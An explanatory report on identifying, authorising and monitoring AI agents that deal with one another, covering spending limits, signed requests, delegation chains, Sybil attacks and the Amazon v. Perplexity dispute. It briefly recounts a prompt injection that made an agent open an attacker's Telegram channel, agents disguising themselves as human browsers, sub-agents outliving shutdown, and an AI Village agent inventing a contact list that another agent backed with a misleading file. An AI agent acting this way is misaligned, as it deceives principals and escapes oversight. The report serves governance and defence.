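# Governing AI agents when it is unclear which agents are dealing with which

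## What links AI agents to one another, and who can see the links

An AI agent is a software system that plans and takes actions toward a goal with limited supervision. Most current agents combine a large language model with a program that repeatedly has it plan a step, take it and check the result. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents, and a smaller number of agents buy, sell and negotiate. When both sides of a deal use agents, the people responsible for one agent may not know whose agent the other is or what model it runs on, and they may not notice that two rival bidders act for the same firm. Anyone who wants to set rules for these dealings, or resolve a dispute afterwards, needs to know which agents are connected to which, but by default nobody has that information.

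Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study the Australian government commissioned from the Gradient Institute, give an invented example of an ordinary purchase. A company that needs server hardware sends a procurement agent, authorised to spend $20,000, into an online marketplace where several suppliers have selling agents. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over a few days. Partway through, someone at the buying company realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access-management system. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, and it closes the deal above the new limit. The buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

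| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Its own instructions, both spending limits, its agent's records, the seller's messages | The seller's lowest price, the model behind the selling agent, whether two competing suppliers share an owner |
| Seller | The offers, the final terms, whatever identity the buying agent presented | The spending limit and its correction, rival sellers' offers |
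| Platform | Bids and messages on its own system, account details, patterns across many deals | What either company told its agent, messages through other channels, models that nobody disclosed |
| Regulator | Public prices, complaints, any records it has the power to demand | The deal itself, until someone reports it |

A changed number in the buyer's own system explains the dispute, and only the buyer can see it. In *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, a talk written for Nordic merchants, Birch (2026) breaks the seller's problem into three questions: which agent placed the order, whom it represents, and whether that person or company authorised the purchase. In the server purchase, the answer to the third question changed halfway through the negotiation, and the seller had no way to notice.

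The company that runs an agent's model can often see the agent's exchanges too. *Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), points out that whoever runs an agent as a service receives all its inputs and outputs by default, while an outside service that the agent calls sees only the requests that reach it. The company running the model may choose not to keep what it receives. By 2024, some cloud providers were selling business customers language models without logging. Google's version kept logs for 72 hours, so the opening messages of a negotiation lasting several days could be gone by the time it ended.

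### The terms

The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. The deployer puts the agent into use and sets its permissions. In the server purchase, the buying company is both. When a travel firm offers a booking agent to holidaymakers, the firm is the deployer and each holidaymaker is a principal. (Chan and colleagues use "deployer" for the company that operates an AI system and serves it to users, which may be the model's developer.) The counterparty is the agent, or its principal, on the other side of a deal.

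An instance is one running copy of an agent. A company can start a hundred instances from one specification, each with its own working context. Chan and colleagues note that copies of the same underlying system can have different tools and behave differently depending on their prompts, so a good record for the software is only weak evidence about the particular copy in a negotiation.

An interaction graph is a map with agents as points and the links between them as lines. Its usefulness depends on what counts as a link. Reid and colleagues count only channels through which one agent affects another, such as a message or a shared file, and treat a shared model as a risk factor instead. A wider definition works better for a supervisor, because two agents that have never communicated can still fail at the same time for the same reason. This definition counts any relation through which one agent's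 behaviour can depend on another's, including a common owner or a common model.

### Five kinds of link

A deal is the easiest link to document. Both sides and the platform have copies of the messages, and a bank or card network has a record of the payment. These records may still mean different things to each side. Reid and colleagues give the example of a data field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" that means something different at each company. Negotiations that fail leave fewer records because no payment is made.

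Delegation links an agent to another agent that carries out part of its task, sometimes a copy of itself that it has started. Whoever runs the delegating agent holds the evidence of the link. A counterparty normally deals only with the last agent in the chain and has to take the rest on trust. In 2024 Chan and colleagues wrote that no methods existed for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. If someone shuts down the supervising agent and the shutdown does not reach its sub-agents, they keep running with nobody in charge of them.

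Agents under common control appear independent but answer to one principal. They do not need to exchange messages, because the principal coordinates them through their instructions. The principal knows about the link but has the strongest motive to hide it, especially in a Sybil attack, where one party poses as many. A bank or platform that checked the account holders' documents may be able to work out the link, and everyone else has to infer it from the agents' behaviour.

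Agents that share a model or a provider tend to share blind spots, but agents on different models can share some too. Reid and colleagues cite a test of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent may therefore not judge independently even if they use different brands of model. Each deployer knows which model it uses, and the provider knows its customers. But to discover that a buyer and seller both rely on its model, the provider would have to match its customer accounts against the marketplace's identities, which it has no routine reason to do.

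The remaining link is a shared environment. One agent changes something, and another reads the change and acts on it, without either addressing the other. Posted prices are the standard commercial example. A pricing agent finds that competitors match its price cuts and follow its increases. After enough rounds, prices can settle well above the competitive level, although no seller's agent has sent another a message. Buyers' agents can produce a different pattern, in which thousands of them switch to the cheapest insurer at once, the insurer raises its price, and they all leave for the next one.

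The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. Reid and colleagues recount that in mid-2025 one agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file whose name suggested it was an export of the list. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, while people repeatedly told them that there was nothing to find. A log of messages alone would not have shown much of this, because the false belief spread from agent to agent through the file.

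The operator of the shared environment has the best evidence of these links, because it has a record of who changed what and when. But it may not have recorded who read the change. If it hasn't, the only remaining evidence is timing, which is ambiguous. Two sellers that raise prices on the same morning may be watching each other, or they may both have received a higher bill from the same wholesaler.

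One transaction can contain several of these links. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which two holidaymakers' agents want the same accommodation on the same date and approach it through a third agent. One of the two gives way in return for payment from the other. A booking record would show the guest and the room, but not the side payment or that a second customer had wanted the room. The paper adds that when different people and organisations control the agents, there may be no single party with access to the state of the whole system.

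### How fast the possible links multiply

There are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs among n agents, because each agent could pair with n − 1 others and counting that way includes every pair twice. Ten agents give 45 possible pairs, a hundred give 4,950 and a thousand give 499,500. Doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs.

The number of possible pairs is a ceiling, since most agents will never meet, but it gives a sense of how little any one participant can see. A firm that runs 10 agents in a market of 1,000 is party to at most 9,945 pairs, about 2% of those possible. Marketplace operators can see more, though perhaps less than they would expect. If the 1,000 agents are split evenly among four platforms, each operator covers 31,125 pairs. Together the four cover about a quarter of all pairs, and the other 375,000 join agents on different platforms. Few deals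 may cross between platforms, but agents on different platforms can still have the same owner or run on the same model.

Ownership also makes part of the job easier because one record can link many agents. A reliable record showing that 50 agents belong to the same company establishes a common owner for all 1,225 pairs. An operator with a limited budget would probably learn more from good ownership records than from reading more messages.

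### Three settings

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum common governance that binds any two agents in an interaction. In its summary of the study, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources stresses that the available safeguards depend on how much governance the agents share, whatever their architecture, task or scale.

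Under what the study calls singular governance, one organisation governs every agent, as in an internal help desk that passes tickets between agents. The organisation chooses the models, can log every action and message, and can give each instance its own identity. It can in principle draw the entire interaction graph, but it may still struggle in practice because the reasoning behind one outcome is scattered across several agents' contexts and there is more activity than people can review. If agents share a service account, the trail may also end before it reaches a responsible person. The organisation can fix these faults itself, and Reid and colleagues judge that mature standards already exist for the identity problem.

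Federated governance covers several organisations that bring agents into a shared space under agreed rules. The participants may write the rules themselves, as a buyer and a supplier do in a standing agreement, or a mediator such as a market operator may set them. The server purchase is an example of federated governance. Each participant's logs, identity system and monitoring stop at the company boundary unless someone builds a connection. A company can therefore have a complete record of its own agents and still miss a pattern of matching price rises that they contribute to. It also cannot tell whether a counterparty's agents run on the same model as its own unless the rules require disclosure.

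Participants can recover some of the links between agents by adopting a common identity system and each signing the records of what their own agents did. An investigator can then join these records into one log. A signature commits the participant to the record but does not prove that the action took place.

In open environments, agents deal with one another under no common authority. A deployer may not know which principal a counterparty belongs to, or even whether the counterparty is an AI. No one has the authority to issue identities to everyone or to require disclosure of owners or models. Commercial platforms can identify the agents they host, but a person who runs an agent on a home computer has no comparable issuer, and an agent that cheats in one deal can present itself as a different agent in the next.

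This ordering is only a tendency. A marketplace with careful records may well know more about its members' agents than a sprawling company knows about its own. Deployers can also misjudge which setting they are in. A company may build a service agent for human customers and regard the system as entirely its own, until a customer sends an agent instead. Reid and colleagues place that interaction under federated governance if the customer has logged in and can be relied on to follow the terms of use, and treat it as open otherwise.

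The setting can change while an agent is running. Researchers at Zenity Labs, a security group, used a prompt injection (an instruction planted in material the agent reads) to make an agent built on the open-source program OpenClaw set up a new chat connection. The agent then accepted and answered messages from an attacker's bot over Telegram. Any records of the intended channel would not include that conversation.

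### How common these dealings are

Deliberate dealings between agents of different owners still appear uncommon. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent startups, and judged in mid-2026 that deliberate coordination between agents was rare even within a single organisation. Coding tools were an exception because they start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Reid and colleagues had not yet found an organisation that intentionally connected agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. Their judgement is an informed impression rather than a survey result, and the acknowledgements thank ten people for advice on industry practice.

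When companies use agents to negotiate, the other party is often a person. Walmart uses agents from a firm called Pactum to bargain with suppliers, and the suppliers' side was still human when the study appeared in August. Agents from HappyRobot negotiate freight rates for operators including DHL, mostly with human carriers. Older, narrower systems already deal with each other, as when advertisers' and publishers' automated bidders routinely meet in auctions that clear within milliseconds. The newer general-purpose agents differ in that they can talk, improvise and come from anywhere.

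Consumers face fewer obstacles to using agents because they don't need approval from a compliance department. By mid-2026 their agents were starting to use companies' customer services. Birch cites Meta's statement that 10 million people in the United States downloaded its Muse agent in 40 days, and that shopping was the most common use.

AI agents completed about one in 6,150 orders (0.016%) on Black Friday, although more than half of shoppers used AI to choose what to buy, according to Manic (2026) in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*. PYMNTS's *Adyen on Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that in June an executive at the payments company Adyen had described the industry as barely off zero, and the Black Friday figure gives little reason to revise that description.

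A count of orders can understate what agents do, though, because a shopper may let an agent compare products and then pay somewhere else herself. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can't Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) reports that retailers cannot tie agents' visits to purchases. Shops also differ in which agents they admit. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) notes that Amazon blocks outside agents, and this keeps the number of orders down whatever shoppers might prefer. None of these figures counts deals with an agent on both sides, and for shop orders the number of such deals can only be lower than the number of orders involving any agent.

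Payment systems are ready for far more agent transactions than now take place. Mastercard says that all its card issuers in Europe can now handle agents' payments, and in July Visa announced live agent transactions there with more than 30 issuers and merchants. Market operators therefore have some time to decide what to record before the number of transactions grows, though no one knows how much.

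### An early statement of the problem

Chan and colleagues wrote *Visibility into AI Agents* in January 2024, when agents still struggled with some simple tasks. They defined visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used, and they assessed three kinds of measures to increase it.

Agent identifiers show that an agent is taking part in an interaction and, if the design allows, which agent it is. The identifier could be as simple as a header on a request to an online service. It could also carry an "agent card" with details of the underlying system, the particular instance and the people or companies behind it. A regulator that received a complaint about a scam could then match the identifier on a transaction to a card and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down.

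Real-time monitoring checks activity as it happens, without requiring anyone to store it. It suits clear rules, such as a spending cap, because the system has to decide immediately. It can also combine signals from many agents. Chan and colleagues suggest correlated price movements as an indicator of collusion, which would reveal some links that run through a shared environment.

Activity logs help investigators work out afterwards what an agent did. They can record which tools the agent used and link its behaviour to a user's choices. Combined logs from several agents can help investigators trace how a fault spread from one to another. Some harms appear only after an agent has stopped running, so its logs may need to be kept beyond that point.

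All three measures depend on the company that runs the agent, which is the scheme's main weakness. A user can download a model and run an agent without any such company, or build an agent from several providers' systems. Chan and colleagues propose also relying on cloud companies, which could notice very large deployments, and on online services, which could refuse agents without identifiers. A refused agent might still use the website as a person would. The other difficulty is privacy. If agents come to handle most of someone's affairs, a full record of what the agents do is close to a full record of what the person does, and governments or companies could abuse it. For these reasons, the paper offers a range of options and does not call for their immediate adoption.

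Since then, Visa has set up a directory of agents, Mastercard has restricted its scheme to registered agents, and AIUC-1, an industry standard, has begun requiring logs of agents' actions. But Reid and colleagues found no infrastructure for monitoring whole populations of agents in open environments.

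## Checking which agent is on the other side of a deal

A seller that knows nothing about the wider network can still examine the agent it is dealing with. It may need to establish six things, in this order: whether the visitor is an agent or a person, which software it is, which running copy of that software it is, which principal it acts for, what that principal has authorised, and whether the authorisation still holds. Passing one check is little evidence that the agent will pass the next, since a genuine copy of a well-known shopping agent may be acting for a thief.

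A hypothetical hotel booking involves all six. A traveller gives her personal agent €900 to spend on a trip to Lisbon by 6 p.m. on Friday. The agent buys a train ticket for €250 and starts a sub-agent to find a room. The sub-agent contacts a hotel, whose agent offers three nights at €180 a night, or €540 in total, with free cancellation. The hotel has never dealt with this sub-agent, which was created within the past hour.

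How much the hotel should check depends on the terms. If the guest pays in advance for a non-refundable room, a payment that clears removes most of the risk. Free cancellation is riskier, because an agent could reserve twenty rooms, keep one and leave the hotel to resell nineteen. Flanagan (2026) makes the same point more generally in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, written after a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Assigning liability, serving agents efficiently and keeping out attackers require different information, and sometimes a service does not need to identify the agent at all.

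### Agent or person, and which software

Browsers and agents normally send a user-agent string, a line of text in each request that names the software, but any program can send any name. Some sites also check the visitor's network address against a list published by the visitor's operator, which works only if the list is up to date. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a draft specification, describes the present methods as inconsistent.

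Web Bot Auth replaces the plain name with a cryptographic signature. The reference page *Web Bot Auth* explains that the company operating an agent generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and publishes the public one at a fixed address on its website. The agent uses the private key to sign selected parts of each request. The hotel's server fetches the public key and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered the signed parts or used a different key.

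A sample request reproduced by WorkOS, a company that sells login software, also includes the key's identifier, the time of signing, an expiry time one hour later and a single-use random value. The expiry time and random value guard against replay, in which someone copies a valid request and sends it again. The random value helps only if the hotel keeps a record of the values it has already accepted.

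A valid signature proves that somebody with the operator's key signed the request, but it does not identify the customer. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for AGI Agent* lists an assistant that makes purchases for its users and publishes a key directory for Web Bot Auth. The listing marks the assistant's access as "intermediary", which means end users can control what it does. A hotel that verified the assistant's signature would learn that the request came through AGI, Inc., but nothing about the traveller.

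The hotel can conclude even less from a missing signature, because an unsigned visitor could be a person, an impostor or a genuine agent. Shopify runs cloud browsers for its own agents, and according to a directory kept by the bot-detection company Fingerprint, it turns on signing one tool at a time, so some genuine Shopify requests are unsigned.

The general method for signing web requests is an established standard, but its application to agents is still a draft. Meunier and Major (2026), who work at Cloudflare and Google, published the current version, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, on 18 August. It expires on 19 February 2027 unless they renew it. The companion draft on registries was due to expire on 27 November 2026. Some companies are already signing their agents' requests. WorkOS names OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser as the first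 agents that Cloudflare classed as signed.

Sites can also try to recognise agents that do not declare themselves. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) presents a framework for fingerprinting them, with a test website and a system for logging what visiting agents do. A site can use a fingerprint to guess what software an agent runs on, but an operator can change the agent's behaviour to avoid recognition.

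### What an agent publishes about itself

Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 so that agents from different companies could exchange tasks. An agent that offers services publishes an Agent Card, a short file at a standard address on its host. In mid-2025, the card had to include a name, a description, a web address, a version number, optional features, accepted and produced formats, and a list of skills, but it did not have to name the agent's owner (Vaziry, Rodriguez Garzon and Küpper, 2025, *Towards Multi-Agent Economies*).

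The publisher writes the card, so a claim there to be good at negotiating is unverified. The web address is more useful because it has to use an encrypted connection, and the ordinary web certificate shows that the traveller's sub-agent has reached whoever controls the hotel's domain. The hotel learns less about the sub-agent, which only sends tasks and can do so without publishing a card.

A2A gives agents three ways to find another agent's card: look at the standard address, search a registry, or use a preset private list. Vaziry and colleagues object that none of these helps an agent find unfamiliar agents on the open internet and judge whether to trust them. They propose putting the cards on a blockchain, where everyone can read an entry but only its owner can change it. An agent's reputation would then grow with how often it is paid. The blockchain would protect cards from tampering,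 but the reputation score looks easy to inflate because an owner with many identities could pay itself.

### Which copy

The hotel may want to check that the copy confirming the booking is the one that agreed to the price. It may also want to refuse one misbehaving copy without shutting out every customer of the same operator. It can do neither if all copies share a single key. Flanagan reports that standards writers have not always distinguished the identity of a piece of software from that of a particular instance, even in OAuth, the common method for letting one online service act for a user at another.

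A more precise design gives each instance its own key. The personal agent would sign a short statement naming the sub-agent's key, the task and an expiry time. The hotel would then ask the sub-agent to sign a fresh random number, which it could do only with the matching private key. But software can copy a key as easily as any other file unless special hardware protects it, and two instances with the same key look identical from outside. The deployer can also change an instance's instructions or model halfway through a negotiation without changing its key.

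### For whom

A decentralised identifier is an address that its holder creates without permission from a central authority. It leads to a document listing the holder's public keys. Anyone who can sign with a matching private key has shown control of the identifier. The other party can then recognise the same holder in later deals, but still does not know who the holder is.

A verifiable credential adds a signed statement from a third party. A bank might sign one to confirm that it has checked the identity documents of the person behind an identifier. The hotel verifies the bank's signature, has the holder sign a random number to prove that the credential is not a stolen copy, and checks that the bank has not withdrawn it. The hotel must also decide whether to trust the bank's checks, which it can't determine through cryptography.

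Checks on companies can build on the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a widely used 20-character code for organisations. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the system. In the verifiable version, GLEIF authorises issuers, an issuer checks a company and signs its credential, and the company can then sign credentials for people who act in its name. In September 2026, GLEIF proposed extending this chain to agents. In *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent*, McConvey (2026) describes the aim as establishing who sent the agent, what it can do and for how long.

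If the traveller is on a business trip, her employer could use such a credential to vouch for the booking. It wouldn't help with a holiday booking, because the code covers organisations and she would be booking as a private individual.

### What the principal has authorised

A party dealing with an agent needs to know what the agent may do, as well as who its principal is. Under *Provable Compliance* (2026), a proposed protocol, an agent has no authority of its own. A record of the authority it has been granted names the principal and the agent, and sets the purpose, permitted counterparties, types of transaction, value limits and period. The record also specifies when the agent must seek further approval, whether it may delegate, and what would end the grant.

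The traveller's personal agent has to pass on a smaller grant than it received. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) states the condition formally. If p is the parent's grant and c is the child's, then

permissions(c) ⊆ permissions(p)

scope(c) ⊆ scope(p)

budget(c) ≤ remaining budget(p)

end time(c) ≤ end time(p)

After the train ticket, the personal agent has €650 left. It can authorise the sub-agent to book a hotel in Lisbon for up to €600 by noon on Friday, because its own authority covers each part of that grant.

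*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes how to check such a chain. The verifier starts with the sub-agent's grant, checking the personal agent's signature, comparing the limits with those the personal agent held when it delegated, and confirming that nobody has revoked the grant. It then repeats these checks on each link up to the original grant, whose signature it also checks. If any link is invalid, the whole chain is invalid. A verifier that applied these rules would reject a sub-agent's grant for €1,000 even if its signature were valid.

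Checking each chain separately can still miss an overspend. Suppose the personal agent starts a second sub-agent on another booking site and also gives it €600. Each grant is below €650, but together they allow €1,200. In a similar case in *Provable Authority* (2026), an agent with $5,000 left in its monthly allowance proposes two $4,000 payments at the same moment. Either payment would fit alone, but together they would exceed the allowance by $3,000. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) recommends a shared record in which each agent reserves part of the limit before it acts, which reduces the amount available to the other. Someone on the traveller's side has to keep that record, because neither hotel can see what the other is selling.

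A principal may also approve a single deal beyond the agent's standing limit. In *Provable Authority*, an agent prepares a $50,000 payment to a new supplier but has no authority to make it. Its principal approves that exact payment, and a second person must also approve it because it exceeds $25,000. The agent's standing limits do not change.

If the sub-agent proves its authority by showing its full credential, the hotel will see that it can spend up to €600 and might raise an earlier offer of €540. *Provable Compliance* proposes showing the other side only the part of the authority it needs to see, which here could be a yes or no for the price in question. But a hotel that can ask repeatedly could still find the limit by getting a yes at €600 and a no at €601. It would be safer for the sub-agent to answer only after the price is settled, or for a platform or payment company to do the check.

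### Whether the authority still holds

The procurement agent in the server purchase described by Reid and colleagues failed at this step when it did not detect that its spending limit had been cut. A signed credential issued on the first day would not have prevented the mistake, because its signature would still have been valid after the cut.

The obvious remedy is to check the authority at the moment someone relies on it. *Provable Compliance* keeps the original grant unchanged and works out at each transaction whether it is still valid. *AGENTCAP* likewise forbids the verifier from relying on the stored result of an earlier check. A seller could apply the same rule by requiring a new check just before it accepts a deal.

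How quickly a withdrawal takes effect depends on how long credentials last and how the hotel checks them. Suppose the traveller cancels her trip at noon on Thursday, when the sub-agent's credential has 24 hours left. If the hotel checks only the signature and expiry time, the sub-agent can keep booking for another day. If the hotel downloads a list of withdrawn credentials every hour, the delay shrinks to about an hour, plus the time the issuer takes to update the list. A live query to the issuer could reduce it to seconds, but the hotel then has to decide what to do when the issuer does not respond. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* recommends short-lived grants, live checks for high-risk actions, and stating the longest acceptable delay in each grant.

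*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that withdrawing an agent's credential does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted, and that nobody can retrieve information the other side has received. A traveller whose agent has already sent a booking request would have to ask the hotel to cancel it. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on agents that use people's online accounts, argues that revocation should also stop pending automated actions, and that users should be able to dismiss an agent without closing their accounts.

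### Where the card networks fit

Card networks have a head start because a card payment already passes through a bank that knows the cardholder. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives a registered agent a token, a substitute for the card number that works only within set conditions. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, approved agents sign their requests to merchants, much as agents do under Web Bot Auth. Google's Agent Payments Protocol adds a mandate, a signed record of what the user has asked the agent to buy.

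Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he lists Google's protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent framework among the contributions to a common standard. He says that Mastercard's framework already supports travel and retail purchases, and that Visa's agent transactions moved from pilots to real deployment within a year. But he also says that merchants and banks hesitate when the stakes are high, because nobody can reliably confirm whom an agent acts for. His organisation develops such standards, so he has a stake in this diagnosis.

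An approved payment shows the hotel that a bank will pay €540 on the traveller's behalf, but not that the sub-agent booked the right dates. If the sub-agent reserved three nights in May instead of March, the payment would still be approved. When a deal is invoiced or a guest pays on arrival, the parties may be committed before any payment passes through the network.

| Mechanism | What a successful check proves | Who vouches | Position in late 2026 |
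|---|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | Nothing by itself | Nobody | In general use |
| Web Bot Auth | The operator's key signed the request | The operator | Draft standard, already in use |
| A2A Agent Card | The web address belongs to the domain shown | The card's publisher | Open protocol since 2025 |
| Decentralised identifier with credential | An issuer made a statement about the key's holder | The issuer | Technical standards exist, but no common issuer for agents |
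| Verifiable Legal Entity Identifier | A registered organisation stands behind the key | GLEIF and its issuers | Proposal for agents |
| Card-network scheme | A recognised agent can make this payment | The network and the cardholder's bank | Live transactions |

### Agents that nobody vouches for

Someone who runs an agent on a home computer can generate a key, publish it on her own website and sign every request correctly. The hotel will then know that the agent controls that website, but no company has checked the owner, and no operator can suspend the agent after a complaint. If the hotel bans it, the owner can buy another web address and start again.

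Issuers could fill this gap, but sellers would have to agree on which ones to trust. The proposals reviewed by Vaziry and colleagues include the Agent Name Service, a registry modelled on the internet's domain name system. It provides verifiable identities but relies on central authorities to certify them, which the decentralised schemes set out to avoid. According to PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (June 2026), the infrastructure for verifying agents and their authority did not yet exist at scale. The US standards agency NIST had started an initiative on agent standards in February. For now, a hotel can accept card-network credentials for payments and business credentials from companies, but it has nothing comparable for an unknown person's self-hosted agent.

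Even a complete set of valid credentials does not show that an agent is competent or well-intentioned. Prosopo's *Web Bot Auth* (2026), from a company that sells bot detection, points out that a verified agent may still do something the site does not want. The sub-agent could have valid credentials and still misread the cancellation terms. An attacker who takes control of it through planted instructions also gains the use of its keys, so its requests will still pass the signature check.

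### How often agents identify themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. Only seven agents published both a stable user-agent string, which names the agent, and the network addresses they use, which a site needs to check that name. Six agents supported Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents.

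The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that at least six of the 30 agents studied use code and network addresses designed to imitate human browsing and get past anti-bot defences.

These figures count products, so they do not measure the share of visits that come from undeclared agents. The researchers relied on public documents and correspondence with developers and did not test the agents, so some of the 21 may identify themselves even though their documentation does not mention it. They also left out agents built for a single field, such as shopping. The count is almost a year old, so it misses newer consumer agents such as Meta's Muse.

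### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best-known dispute over an undeclared agent is between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, whose web browser, Comet, has an optional shopping assistant. The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating Amazon's site. Amazon receives requests from the customer's own browser, logged in to the customer's account, so it knows whose account is being used but may not know that an assistant is involved.

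In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome and demanded that it act transparently. Amazon sued the following month, arguing in its complaint, quoted on the blog Educated Guesswork, that agents must identify themselves so that Amazon can protect its customers. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity said Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor that undermined its advertising. On 9 March 2026, a federal judge barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected. The appeals court suspended that order while it considered the case.

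On 4 August the Ninth Circuit overturned the order. Its opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) put the missing user-agent string at the core of the dispute, but decided the narrower question of who "accesses" Amazon's computers under a federal anti-hacking law. The judges held that the user does, using the assistant as a tool, because Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win under that law or its Californian counterpart. The court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and it left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused Amazon's request to reconsider on 10 September.

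Amazon then turned to contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that was inconsistent with data from its own servers. Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon objected that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent cannot see passwords.

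It is still unclear whether a site can use its terms to force an agent to declare itself. The dispute also shows why agent operators hesitate to declare their agents voluntarily. The user-agent string Amazon wanted would have let Amazon block Comet, so an agent that declares itself can lose access that a disguised one keeps. A market operator that wants truthful identification will probably have to give declared agents something in return, such as reliable access.

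### What identification reveals about the user

An identifier that helps the hotel recognise an agent may also help others track its user. Flanagan gives the example of someone whose agent looks for a flight that suits her medical condition, costs less than a set limit and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. Ordinary web tracking might show that she visited airline sites, while a record of the agent's instructions could show what she was trying to do and why. If the agent presents the same identifier to an airline, a clinic and a recruiter, they could connect her dealings with all three.

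A service can often check an agent's authority without learning who granted it. Flanagan makes this distinction herself, but worries that information exchanged to establish trust could still link a person's activities to one another. In the hotel booking, the traveller's bank could sign a credential confirming that an unnamed customer has authorised this room at this price. The hotel would verify the bank's signature and hold the room. Newer signature schemes also let the holder reveal one part of a credential and conceal the rest.

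Many countries require hotels to register their guests, so a hotel may learn the user's name at check-in. A shop that delivers goods needs an address. In such cases the credential can hide the user's name only during the negotiation.

If the sub-agent shows the same key or signature to ten hotels, they can compare records and see that one customer approached them all, even if none knows her name. Using a new key for each hotel prevents this, but it also stops the hotels from recognising a customer who keeps cancelling and makes it easier for one owner to pose as many different owners.

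The terms of an authorisation can also identify a person. A request for a step-free room near a particular hospital on particular dates may fit only one person. Concealing that person's name does little to protect their identity if the hotel needs those details to find a suitable room.

Privacy also conflicts with quick revocation. When the hotel asks the bank whether a credential is still valid, the bank learns where its customer is trying to stay. The hotel can avoid this by downloading the bank's full list of withdrawn credentials and checking it privately, but the list may be an hour old.

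Finally, somebody must be able to find the traveller if her agent reserves twenty rooms and abandons nineteen. If the bank keeps a record linking each credential to a customer, a court can order the bank to name her. But a thief or an employee misusing the record can also identify her and everyone else on it.

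## Finding agents that share an owner or a model

Ten agents that ask a hotel for rooms with ten valid keys may represent ten customers or only one, because anyone can generate another key for free. This matters wherever a market counts agents as if they were independent, for instance when it ranks sellers by their number of good reviews or limits each customer to one discount.

### Why separate identities do not show separate owners

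The term "Sybil attack" comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which dealt with peer-to-peer storage networks. These networks copy a file to several computers so that no single dishonest machine can destroy it. This protection fails if one machine uses several names and receives all the copies. Douceur asked how a computer that knows the others only through their messages could detect this. It can rely on a trusted agency, run its own tests, or take the word of other computers.

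A market's own tests of whether two agents have different owners are weak, because the only direct proof is a task that one owner could not have done alone. Suppose a market admits any agent that solves a puzzle within a minute, and makes the puzzle easy enough for a home laptop. Someone who rents a thousand times as much computing power as the laptop has can pass as a thousand agents. The market would also have to test everyone at the same moment. If it tests applicants one by one, an owner can reuse the same machine to solve each puzzle under a new name, without limit.

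Vouching has similar problems. If a market admits any agent that three members vouch for, an owner who gets three agents in can have them vouch for as many more as she likes. Even an owner who can pass only one test at a time can get many agents in if members run their tests at different times. She presents one name to three members this week and another to three others next week. She can get 100 identities accepted this way in a market with 300 honest members, according to Douceur's formula.

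Douceur concluded that without a central authority the attack is always possible, except under conditions that no large system can meet. Some systems depend on an authority without their designers realizing it. One storage network he mentions identified computers partly by their internet addresses, so it relied on the bodies that allocate those addresses. A privacy feature proposed by people unconnected with the network would have weakened that protection. A marketplace that allows one agent per phone number runs the same kind of risk because it relies on phone companies.

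### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, advertised 1.5 million registered agents. At the end of January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change its database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database listed about 17,000 human owners, or an average of 88 agents per owner. Moltbook did not limit how fast anyone could register agents, so a short program could have created millions of them. It also did not check that an "agent" was an AI, so a person could post as one by sending a simple web request.

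The count of owners came from a table in Moltbook's database, so the company could have published it at any time. The figure is rough because the table listed accounts, and nothing in the disclosure suggests that Moltbook had checked who held them. One person may have had several. The average of 88 agents per owner could also mean that most owners had one or two agents and a few had tens of thousands.

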